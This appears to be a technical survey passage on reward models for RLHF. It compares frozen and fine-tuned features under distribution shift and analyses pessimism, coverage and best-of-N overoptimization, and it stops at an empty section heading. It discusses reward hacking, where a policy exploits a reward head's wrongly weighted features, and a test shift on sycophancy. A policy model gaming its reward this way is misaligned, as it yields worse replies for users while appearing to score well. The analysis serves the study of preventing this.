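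The argument requires good features and a large shift. If the pretrained feature in the example were $x_1 + 1.6x_2$, the frozen head would compute $2x_1 + 3.2x_2$, while fine-tuning would reach almost exactly the correct answer because its two errors cancel. Kumar and colleagues consider this cancellation unlikely, but they found that fine-tuning can outperform a frozen head under shift when the features come from a weaker pretraining method.

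The comparison also assumes that one scoring rule is correct for both the old and new data. This is reasonable for images, since a sketch and a photo of a bear should get the same label. It is much less reasonable for preferences, since two datasets may come from annotators with different instructions and tastes.

Real networks also match the theory only loosely. In the simple model, fine-tuning doesn't move features in unseen directions. In the network Kumar and colleagues measured, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167 on average, nearly 90% as far as those of familiar images. The difference fits the prediction but is small, so the theory may explain only part of the lost accuracy.

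### The same comparison on preferences

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on text in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference comparisons, starting from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B. They then evaluated the models on held-out pairs from the same collection, on MT-Bench and on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The last column shows their method, GRM, which fine-tunes the model with an extra loss.

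| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen | Fine-tuned | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Same collection | 62.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Same collection | 63.9% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2% | 69.1% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Same collection | 63.8% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
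| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

With 400,000 training pairs, the frozen model trails the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points on familiar data, 7.0 on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, the gaps shrink to 4.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points. With 8,000, the frozen model still trails on familiar data, but it ties on MT-Bench and leads by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment. Distribution shift and scarce labels both improve the frozen model's relative performance, as the theory would suggest, but rarely enough for it to beat the fine-tuned model.

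The 8,000-pair result is weak evidence that fine-tuning distorts the features, though Yang and colleagues treat it as confirmation. It is a single win on HHH-Alignment, which has only about 220 comparisons. Each accuracy therefore has a standard error of about three points, and a lead of 3.7 could easily be chance. The pattern across all nine rows is better evidence than any single row.

Increasing the training data from 8,000 to 400,000 pairs raised the frozen model's accuracy on familiar data only from 62.2% to 63.8%, while the fine-tuned model gained six points. The frozen model's head had apparently learned nearly all it could from these features with 8,000 pairs, so its errors at 400,000 come from the features or the form of the head. That form is unclear because the paper's main text calls the head nonlinear, while its appendix says that all the baseline models have linear heads.

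The fine-tuned models here were trained with LoRA, which limits how much training can change them. The base model is also a small one from 2024, and a larger model may represent more of what people like. These numbers are therefore poor evidence of how large the gap between frozen heads and fine-tuned models would be today.

#### Other comparisons

Frozen features also did better in Sun and colleagues' embedding experiments when labels were few or noisy. The features always came from Gemma 2B, while the replies came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B. The pattern was the same for all three, so a head can work on features from a different model than the one that generated the reply. The small networks on frozen features also beat fully trained GPT-2 reward models in every setting, which shows that good frozen features can work better than fine-tuning a weaker model.

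These experiments varied the number of labels from 500 to 10,000 and the error rate from about 5% to 45%. But each one trained and tested on replies from the same writer, so they don't show whether freezing helps on new kinds of data.

Freezing only part of the model gives mixed results. *GRAM* (2025) includes partly frozen models among its baselines. Freezing raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points but lowered its score on data from the training source by 1.4 points. A 3-billion-parameter model had no similar gain. The paper suggests that it matters which parameters are frozen, and that freezing the embedding layer may have been a poor choice for the smaller model.

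The caption experiments in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* provide a direct test on newer models. Fine-tuning had no clear advantage over the frozen head when the training data were edited captions and the test data were model-written replies, which is a large shift. It helped a great deal with RLAIF-V comparisons, which are much closer to the benchmark. This pattern fits the account by Kumar and colleagues better than the text results do, perhaps because the frozen features were already good for checking captions.

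### Fine-tuning with limited movement

If frozen features lack some of what determines preferences, and free fine-tuning damages what they have, an obvious compromise is to let them move but limit the damage. GRM does this by giving the model a second job. It keeps the original output layer, which predicts the next token, alongside the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and the total loss is

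$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\big).$$

The text loss falls when the model gives the chosen reply a higher probability, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text. This constraint is fairly weak. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so a chosen reply with a log-probability of $-100$ has a text loss of about 10, which adds 0.1 to the total. A reward head that scores both replies equally adds 0.69.

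The paper derives this loss from an adversarial setup in which a reward model is trained against a policy that maximizes its reward under a KL penalty. The optimal policy has a known formula, and substituting it gives the reward loss plus two losses on the text, one of which raises the probability of chosen replies. The derivation treats the policy and the reward as two forms of the same function, but GRM uses two separate output layers. The derivation therefore does not guarantee that the trained model resists such a policy, and optimization experiments are needed to test whether it does.

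GRM was more accurate than both the frozen and the ordinary fine-tuned model in every row of the table. Its largest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 8.4 points, on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs. In a larger test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B, and the resulting model scored 87.0 on RewardBench. An existing reward model with the same base model and training data scored 84.7.

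One of the most impressive gains is less solid. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, GRM with a linear head raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 78.3, but more than half of that gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing, a small change to the loss that discourages overconfidence, raised the reasoning score to 79.7 without adding a text loss. The ordinary model's reasoning score was evidently fragile, and several changes could raise it.

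A linear head did about as well as a nonlinear one in these tests. With the text loss above, the linear head scored higher in three of four comparisons on RewardBench and 0.1 points lower in the fourth. When training can change the features, it can put the useful information into a linear form, so a more complex head adds little.

#### Anchoring the hidden states

GRM preserves the ability to write text, which doesn't necessarily keep the hidden states where they were. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, restrict the hidden states directly. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training and adds a penalty for the distance between the two models' states. For a reply of $T$ tokens and hidden states with $d$ entries, the distance is

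$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| h_t - h_t^{\text{original}} \right\|^2.$$

The loss for each pair adds $\lambda$ times the distances for its two replies. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large $\lambda$ would amount to freezing the hidden states. By default, the penalty applies to the last layer, which the reward head reads. In one run, the penalty increased training time by 14%, but the finished reward model takes no more compute to use.

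The experiments use weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from correct labels and then labels new pairs to train a larger model. The small Llama and Qwen models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the large ones had 8 billion. Le and colleagues trained the models on one dataset and tested them on others about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The table shows results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of comparisons made by people.

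| Strength of penalty, $\lambda$ | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 0.0001 | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 0.001 | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.01 | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |

A small penalty helps a good deal, but larger ones help less. The smallest penalty tested was 0.0001, so the best value could be smaller still. The features apparently need to change for the model to learn the preferences well, which is an indirect argument against freezing them completely.

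Le and colleagues tried other ways of limiting change. Early stopping and a smaller LoRA matrix gave smaller gains than ANCHOR on all three datasets. Penalizing the distance between the weights instead of the hidden states scored about one point higher than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but four points lower on Anthropic Helpful.

They also shrank the LoRA update after training. Reducing it to three quarters of its size improved accuracy under shift, but reducing it to one quarter lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 to about 52%. The head had been trained on the fully updated features, and the paper does not report refitting it, so this drop doesn't show that the original features are useless. Kumar and colleagues' theory would predict poor accuracy from this kind of mismatch between head and features.

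Across all 24 transfers between datasets, ANCHOR beat unrestricted fine-tuning by an average of only 0.9 points, compared with 1.1 points on familiar data. So the benefit is not specific to distribution shift, and some of it may come from keeping the large model from copying the small model's labelling errors. The gain of nearly seven points on Anthropic Helpful was the largest of the 24, and ANCHOR did worse than unrestricted fine-tuning in at least five.

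ANCHOR failed most clearly when Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. It scored 56.8%, below both unrestricted training and the small model that supplied the labels (both 59.4%). Stronger penalties made the result worse, as did anchoring the middle layers. A large Qwen model trained on correct labels reached only 58.4%, so the small model's errors can't be the main cause. What Qwen learns from HelpSteer3 seems to predict the Anthropic labels poorly, with or without anchoring.

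#### Probing the features after training

Le and colleagues tested whether anchoring preserves useful information by freezing the trained Llama models and fitting a new linear probe to each on correct HelpSteer3 labels.

| Features from | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted fine-tuning | 71.1% | 55.1% | 69.3% |
| ANCHOR | 75.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |

The probe does better on anchored features, most clearly on the first two datasets. Refitting the head with correct labels barely helped the unrestricted model on Anthropic Helpful, where its own head had scored 54.4%, so a bad head doesn't fully explain the low score. Either the features have lost useful information, or they still contain it but the head doesn't learn to use it from the HelpSteer3 labels.

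The experiment lacks a probe on the original model. A score of 60% on Anthropic Helpful would have meant that anchoring preserved what the model's features already captured, while 55% would have meant that anchored training added something new. The probe would also have allowed a direct comparison between frozen and fine-tuned features on a 2024 model under several distribution shifts.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Le and colleagues compare their methods with fitting the head before fine-tuning, the remedy that worked best on images. It would be a natural baseline because it is simpler than either method and takes almost no extra compute.

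### Shifts designed to mislead

Ordinary datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what a reward model got wrong. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) designed 69 distribution shifts more deliberately. Some are large, such as training on Python problems and testing on American history. Others test for a particular mistake, such as preferring a disobedient reply when the prompt offers \$100 for disobeying.

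The best method tested on frozen features, Mass Mean Shift, involves almost no training. It selects the 48 attention heads whose outputs at the last token best predict the training labels, then computes the average difference in those outputs between good and bad replies. A new reply scores well if its outputs lie in that direction. This is close to the first step of training a linear head from zero weights, when every pair has equal influence.

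For each shift, Clymer and colleagues measured

$$\frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the new data and $Z$ is the accuracy of always choosing the reply to which the original model gives the higher average log-probability per token. $T$ is the accuracy possible with training on the new kind of data. On a benchmark of 15 shifts, Mass Mean Shift with LLaMA-30B scored 12% and LoRA fine-tuning scored 4%, where perfect transfer would score about 48%. LoRA was ahead on familiar data, with an accuracy of 94% against 86%.

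Frozen features did clearly better on the 15 shifts, but Clymer and colleagues had chosen those shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, which favours any alternative. On the shifts that were meant only to be large, the two methods had the same average score, 7%.

The results for individual shifts weaken the case further, because nearly all of the advantage comes from two of the 15. On the other 13, the methods have almost the same average. In the more important of the two, the preferred reply was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in testing. LoRA got nearly every test pair wrong, while Mass Mean Shift got about 60% right, only slightly better than random guessing. Random guessing also beat LoRA by a wide margin here, which means that much of the advantage comes from learning the misleading cue less thoroughly.

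The second shift tested for sycophancy by checking whether the reward model would favour replies that echo a user's mistake. Mass Mean Shift scored 23% and LoRA scored −10%. This is a better example of frozen features helping, but it is only one case, and Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

Clymer and colleagues also found that a reward model can stay accurate after a large change of subject. After fine-tuning on Python problems, LLaMA-30B judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. But a model trained on code got only 42% right when instructions asked for a wrong answer. Across all 69 shifts, the fine-tuned model agreed with the simple probability rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct label on only 66%. It may have learned to favour replies that are common in ordinary text, which are usually also the better replies. Good accuracy on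 a new subject is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what its developers wanted, whether or not they froze the features.

### Which shifts favour which method

A change in wording is probably the easiest kind of distribution shift for a frozen head. In the agreement task used by Razin and colleagues, the original features already worked well enough on paraphrases that fine-tuning could add little, but the same does not hold for a change of subject.

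For new prompts and new writers, the gap between frozen heads and fine-tuned models on familiar data is a useful guide to which will do better, because it indicates how much the frozen features lack. In the image experiments, frozen heads scored about two points lower on familiar data and seven points higher under shift. On Unified-Feedback with 400,000 pairs, they scored eight points lower on familiar data and also did worse under shift. The RLAIF-V results follow the same pattern. The gap is only a rough guide, since on the satellite images frozen heads scored seven points lower on familiar data but almost five points higher under shift.

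A developer can measure the gap between a frozen head and a fine-tuned model on held-out pairs, without any data from the new distribution. If the gap is small, there is a decent case for freezing, and a stronger one when labels are few. If it is large, light regularization is probably a better choice, and GRM has the best results on text so far.

Freezing may also protect abilities that the training pairs don't cover. The 24-billion-parameter judge that Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned lost accuracy on safety comparisons while improving on the rest. A frozen model would have kept any information about safety in its hidden states, though a head trained on other comparisons might not have used it.

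Neither method helps much when the labelling rule changes. Suppose annotators for one dataset prefer cautious medical answers and those for another prefer direct ones. The best head for the first dataset will then be wrong on many pairs in the second, even with perfect features. Le and colleagues' results suggest that differences between datasets matter a great deal. On average, large models fine-tuned on correct labels from one dataset scored 5.2 points lower on a second dataset than models trained on the second. Using a weaker model's labels lowered scores by a further 1.2 points without anchoring and 0.2 points with it. Anchoring therefore removed most of the loss from weak labels, but not the larger loss from switching datasets.

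The 5.2 points can't all be due to labelling rules. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the prompts differ too. Separating these causes would require people to label the same replies under different instructions.

When a surface cue reverses, the best remedy is usually better training data. Clymer and colleagues replaced a few of the 650 training examples with examples from the new distribution, and for most of the shifts they tried, about six were enough to change the results dramatically. Length was an exception. The fine-tuned model still preferred short replies when 10% of its training examples favoured long ones, so a developer who suspects a length bias will need more than a few corrective examples.

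The shift that matters most in RLHF comes from the policy, whose replies change during training. Ordinary benchmarks don't reproduce this shift, so *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best of the policy's own samples. Le and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by choosing the best of four replies to UltraFeedback prompts. Anchored models picked the top reply 2.2 percentage points more often than unrestricted ones. However, choosing among four replies puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, and a policy in training will search much harder for replies that the reward model overrates.

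## Why optimizing against a linear head can fail

A policy trained against a linear head learns to write replies with a high score $w \cdot h$. A reply can score high because it is good, or because it has a lot of a feature whose weight is wrong. The wrong weight may hardly matter on ordinary test pairs, since the feature barely varies there, but optimization favours replies in which the feature is extreme.

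With frozen features, a developer can calculate in advance which weights the training comparisons leave uncertain. This makes the failure easier to predict and guard against. But the calculation assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, which nobody can guarantee.

### How well the comparisons constrain a score

A comparison provides information about the weights only along the direction in which the two replies differ. The matrix

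$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top}, \qquad d_i = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$$

adds up these differences over all training pairs. Divided by $n$, it is the covariance matrix of the differences, measured around zero. It describes coverage, meaning how well the comparisons constrain the head in each direction. The uncertainty of the score of a vector $h$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{h^{\top} M^{-1} h}.$$

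Suppose there are two features. The replies differ by one unit of the first feature in 100 training pairs and by one unit of the second in two pairs. Then $M = \text{diag}(100, 2)$. The uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$ for a unit vector along the first axis and $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for a unit vector along the second.

If people are nearly evenly split on each pair, the standard error of a score is about twice this quantity. The first weight is then known to within about 0.2 and the second to within about 1.4, so if the true weight on the second feature is −0.5, the head could easily learn +0.5.

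When there are fewer pairs than features, some directions have no coverage. With 1,000 pairs and the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B, there are at least 1,048 such directions. $M$ then has no inverse, so researchers usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to it.

A direction that the training differences barely cover can cause more error than one they don't cover at all. If gradient descent starts from zero, the head's weight stays at zero along any uncovered direction, so that direction has no effect on the reward. Along a thinly covered direction, one or two noisy labels can produce a large weight with the wrong sign. If the head is instead initialized randomly, it keeps its random starting weights along uncovered directions.

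### A policy that trusts the head

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this picture into a theorem. They assume fixed features, a true reward that is linear in them, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving out a small regularization term, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned weights $\hat{w}$ and the true weights $w^*$ satisfy

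$$\sqrt{(\hat{w}-w^*)^{\top} M\, (\hat{w}-w^*)} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{m + \log(1/\delta)},$$

where $m$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the lowest curvature of the loss over the score gaps that the model allows. The error in the score of $h$ is at most the right-hand side times $\sqrt{h^{\top}M^{-1}h}$. More data therefore helps only in the directions that the data cover. The bound is also very cautious. If score gaps can reach 5, then $1/\gamma$ is about 150.

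A small error on the training pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, as Zhu and colleagues show with four possible replies to one prompt. The true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between replies A and B, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison is between B and C, which differ only in the first. B's true reward is 1 point lower than C's, but under the Bradley-Terry model B wins that comparison 27% of the time.

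The table shows what happens when B wins and there are 1,000 comparisons of A with B, assuming the head has learned the second weight correctly. The first weight rises to 1.36, where the paper's limit on the length of the weight vector stops it. The last column subtracts 1.5 times the uncertainty from each score.

| Reply | Features | True reward | Learned score | Uncertainty | Pessimistic score |
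|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

A greedy policy, which always picks the highest learned score, chooses A and loses one point compared with D. More comparisons of A with B won't help, because they give no information about the first weight. The paper proves that the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many such comparisons are added to the dataset. A pessimistic policy subtracts the uncertainty from each score before choosing, so it picks D.

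The multiplier of 1.5 is only for illustration. The theorem's multiplier is far larger, and with it the pessimistic policy would choose D over C only after many more comparisons.

The guarantee for pessimism only requires the data to cover the best policy's replies well. It also holds when any other policy is the comparison, so a pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. If the best replies are unusual, a pessimistic policy may avoid them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

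Only score gaps have meaning, so uncertainty has to be measured relative to a reference. Suppose every comparison is between replies with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so each reply's own score has unlimited uncertainty, even though the comparisons constrain the gap between the two scores well. The paper's solution is to subtract a reference vector, such as the most common feature vector in the data, from all the features. In the table, reply C is the reference.

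*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, a policy optimized directly against the estimated reward has guarantees of the same order as a pessimistic one. This is because the best penalized policy can raise a reply's probability only by a limited factor. That limit can still be very large, about 22,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. In the four-reply example, a penalized policy would still shift toward A and B after the one misleading label. The guarantees require comparisons that cover the kinds of replies the starting policy writes.

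### Choosing the best of 100

The harm from a wrong weight depends on how much the feature varies among the candidate replies. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, normally distributed features with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and $s$. The true reward is $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, but the head has learned $x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Its weight on $x_2$ is off by 1, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 in the earlier example.

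Because the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, the average true reward of replies with proxy score $r$ is a fixed multiple of $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true} \mid \text{proxy} = r] = \frac{1 - 0.25s^2}{1 + 0.25s^2}\; r.$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two rewards, and the denominator is the variance of the proxy. The highest of $N$ proxy scores averages $\sqrt{1+0.25s^2}\; m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal numbers. The expected true reward of the selected reply is therefore

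$$\frac{1 - 0.25s^2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25s^2}}\; m_N.$$

For $N = 100$, $m_N$ is about 2.51.

| Standard deviation of $x_2$ | Pairwise accuracy | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 37% | −1.1 | −1.7 | −2.2 |

Optimizing against the same head improves the replies in the first row and makes them worse in the last. Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own replies would reveal the difference, but accuracy on other data might not. For example, if $x_2$ had a standard deviation of only 0.2 in the test pairs, the head would rank 94% of them correctly.

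A head that scored replies by $x_1$ alone would be safer here, gaining 2.5 from best-of-100 in all three rows. A perfect head would gain more, 2.8 in the first row and 4.5 in the last, because it could also use $x_2$.

In each row, the true reward moves in only one direction as $N$ grows, because $m_N$ rises with $N$ and its multiplier is fixed. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves the same way. The optimal policy shifts the average of the features but not their spread, so the expected true reward changes by $(1-0.25s^2)/\beta$. When $s = 3$, this change is $-1.25/\beta$, so a stronger penalty makes the drop smaller but can't turn it into a gain.

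### Where a rise and fall can come from

In practice, true reward often rises and then falls as optimization continues. A linear head can produce this pattern too, but only if at least one assumption of the Gaussian model fails.

One possibility is that the proxy is a good guide over most of its range and a bad one at the top. Let $t(u)$ be the average true reward of replies at percentile $u$ of the proxy score, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. Best-of-N then has an expected true reward of

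$$\int_0^1 t(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the peak by setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. Suppose that people like detail up to a point but the head's score keeps rising with it, so that the true reward is $t(u) = u - u^{20}$. The true reward rises until about the 85th percentile and falls back to zero at the top. Its expected value is 0.45 for a single reply, 0.63 for the best of four or five, 0.58 for the best of 10, and 0.16 for the best of 100.

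A mixture of good and bad replies can have the same effect, even if each group is Gaussian. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives correct and wrong answers separate normal distributions of proxy scores, each with its own mean and standard deviation. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

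$$N^* = e^{k^2/2},$$

where $k$ is the gap between the two means divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. With a difference of 1 in the means and 0.5 in the standard deviations, this happens at about 7 replies. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, it happens at about 260. The formula is a rough guide to scale and doesn't give the exact best $N$.

Heavy tails are a third cause. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy as the true reward plus an independent error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If both parts are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, nearly all of the highest proxy scores come from extreme errors,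 so selecting for them leaves the average true reward where it started. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that when rewards are bounded, the tail of the error similarly determines whether the true reward under best-of-N keeps rising, levels off or returns to its starting average.

Heavy tails are probably not the main problem for linear heads. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 replies from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. Most current models also normalize the final hidden state, which limits its length and therefore any linear score. But a bounded score can still behave like a heavy-tailed one within its range. The independence assumption is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and it fails in the Gaussian example. The error there is $x_2$ itself, which lowers the true reward, so selection can push quality below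 its starting level, not just back to it.

Finally, the policy can change during training. If it begins with $s = 1$ and learns to write more varied replies, the multiplier falls to zero at $s = 2$ and then turns negative. Beyond that point, picking the highest-scoring reply does harm, even though the head and the people it represents haven't changed.

### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) propose a form of pessimism that needs no covariance matrix. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's hidden states on typical replies. The network's predictions should be worse on unusual replies, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each reply's score before choosing the best of N.

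They support this method with a theorem in which the true and learned rewards are both linear. The theorem assumes that the hidden states of a policy's replies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. It also assumes that the two rewards agree exactly on a small set of covered directions, $V$, and that the true reward depends only on $V$. The proof further requires the features inside $V$ to be uncorrelated with those outside it, although the theorem doesn't list this as an assumption.

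Under these conditions, ordinary best-of-N obtains a fixed share of the attainable true reward:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q}}, \qquad q = \frac{\text{variance of the learned score from outside } V}{\text{variance of the learned score from inside } V}.$$

The share is 71% if the two variances are equal and 32% if the outside variance is nine times as large. The true reward still rises with $N$ in both cases, so the theorem doesn't explain the declines that Yu and colleagues observe. The Gaussian example behaves differently because its true reward depends on the badly estimated feature, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

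By the theorem, a good enough penalty also limits the loss to a constant that doesn't depend on $N$. Since the attainable reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, the share lost goes to zero as $N$ grows, but this can happen very slowly. Suppose the inside and outside variances are both 1 and there is one uncovered feature. With 100 replies, the best could gain 2.51, ordinary best-of-N gains 1.77, and the theorem guarantees only 1.71 for a perfect penalty. The guarantee overtakes ordinary best-of-N at around 200 replies.

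With 100 uncovered features of variance 1 and the same $q$, the guarantee doesn't overtake ordinary best-of-N until $N$ exceeds $10^{150}$. The bound is loose, but the penalty also adds noise, because the distance from $V$ now varies from reply to reply for reasons unrelated to the head's error. At $N = 100$, the penalty would lower the expected gain from about 1.8 to 1.6.

The experiments also differ from the theorem in how they train the small network. The theorem assumes that it trains only on replies inside $V$, but the experiments train it on the policy's own replies, which spread outside $V$ in the Gaussian model. The theorem is therefore best read as illustrating why the penalty could work, and the case for using it depends on the experiments.

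### Preparing for the worst weights

Another approach is to consider all the weight vectors that are consistent with the data and train the policy against the least favourable one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this using only the last layer of a reward model. They bound the error in a reply's score by

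$$b\sqrt{h^{\top} M_D^{-1} h} + \text{constant}, \qquad M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{all training replies}} h h^{\top}.$$

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the constant allows for error in the features themselves.

$M_D$ adds up individual replies, while $M$ adds up differences between replies. Suppose a feature is +1 for English and −1 for French, and both replies in all 100 training pairs are in English. The training loss is then the same whatever the feature's weight, so we learn nothing about that weight from the comparisons. But $M_D$ includes 200 replies with a value of +1, so the uncertainty along this feature is only $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. A French reply gets the same low figure, since squaring removes the sign. The bound can't be right in such a direction, and using differences would fix this.

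The policy's objective has a useful property. Let $g$ be the average hidden state of the policy's replies minus that of a set of reference replies, such as good answers written by people. The worst weights in the confidence region lower the policy's advantage by

$$b\sqrt{g^{\top} M_D^{-1} g}.$$

Penalizing the average of the replies is less cautious than penalizing each reply separately. With the matrix $\text{diag}(100, 2)$, suppose two replies lie one unit either side of the reference along the second axis. Penalized separately, each would receive a penalty of $0.71b$. Their average matches the reference, so the penalty on the average is zero. Errors in the weight cancel between these two replies, so the lower penalty is reasonable if the aim is a good average, but it does not protect the person who receives the worse reply.

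The size of the confidence region is another weakness. In theory, $b$ is calculated from the data and a chosen probability of error. Zhang and colleagues instead tried four values of $b^2$ between 1 and 15 and kept the one that worked best in validation, so the region no longer has a known probability of containing the true weights.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead assume that the true reward has a known correlation with the proxy on a reference policy's replies, and they train against the worst reward that has this correlation. One version of their method allows that reward to be any function, while another requires it to be a weighted sum of known features.

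The Gaussian example shows how much the guarantee improves when the true reward is linear. With $s = 1$, the true reward and the proxy have a correlation of 0.6. If the policy moves its average features by $\delta$ standard deviations in the proxy's direction, a linear true reward rises by $0.6\delta$ standard deviations, however far the policy moves. If the true reward can be any function with that correlation, the guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.15 standard deviations when $\delta$ is near 0.5 and disappears by $\delta = 0.9$. Beyond that point, the true reward could fall below its starting value.

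In this example the linear guarantee doesn't change what the policy should do. Ignoring scale, only two weight vectors have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. One is the true reward, with weights of about (0.89, −0.45), and the other is (0.18, 0.98). The safest direction is halfway between them, which is the direction of the proxy.

The linear version in the paper also requires every weight to be zero or positive. This makes sense for features that a designer knows to be good, but an entry in a hidden state has no such meaning. In the example, the requirement excludes the true reward and leaves only (0.18, 0.98). A policy trained against those weights would mostly increase $x_2$ and make its replies worse. A developer using frozen language-model features should drop the requirement. The correlation is also unknown unless someone measures the true reward, so Liu and colleagues choose it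 by searching over several values.

### What freezing changes

Freezing the language model fixes the map from text to features, so a developer can compute $M$ once and reuse it. With 2,048 features, $M$ has about 4 million entries, and finding the uncertainty of a new reply takes one matrix multiplication. The infinite-width assumption is also unnecessary because training can't change the features. In a fine-tuned reward model, the score is a nonlinear function of the weights, and Zhu and colleagues' error bound for such models contains a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow. They leave open whether this term can be removed.

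The same matrix can be used to decide which comparisons to collect next. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs whose difference has the largest uncertainty. In the example with $M = \text{diag}(100, 2)$, another 98 comparisons along the second axis would lower its uncertainty from 0.71 to 0.10. During reinforcement learning, the policy's high-scoring replies are a good source of such pairs.

Freezing the reward model does not restrict the policy, which can still find replies in directions that the training data covers poorly. The policy can also exploit errors that the features don't capture. If a correct proof and a flawed one have the same hidden state, they get the same score and the same uncertainty, so pessimism can't favor the correct one.

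All the guarantees about weights also fail when the true reward isn't linear in the features. In the earlier example, 80% of prompts call for a long reply, and the head's only feature is length. With 10,000 pairs that differ by two units of length, $M$ is 40,000, and the uncertainty of a two-unit gap is 0.01. By this measure, longer replies are almost certainly better, which is false for the other 20% of prompts. More comparisons of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty further, without correcting the error.

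Biased labels cause the same problem even when the reward is linear. If annotators reliably choose confident replies over accurate ones, the comparisons cover confidence very well, so the estimated weight on confidence is wrong but has little uncertainty. Pessimism doesn't correct this error because it only protects against uncertainty in the weights.

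## Best-of-N and reinforcement learning experiments

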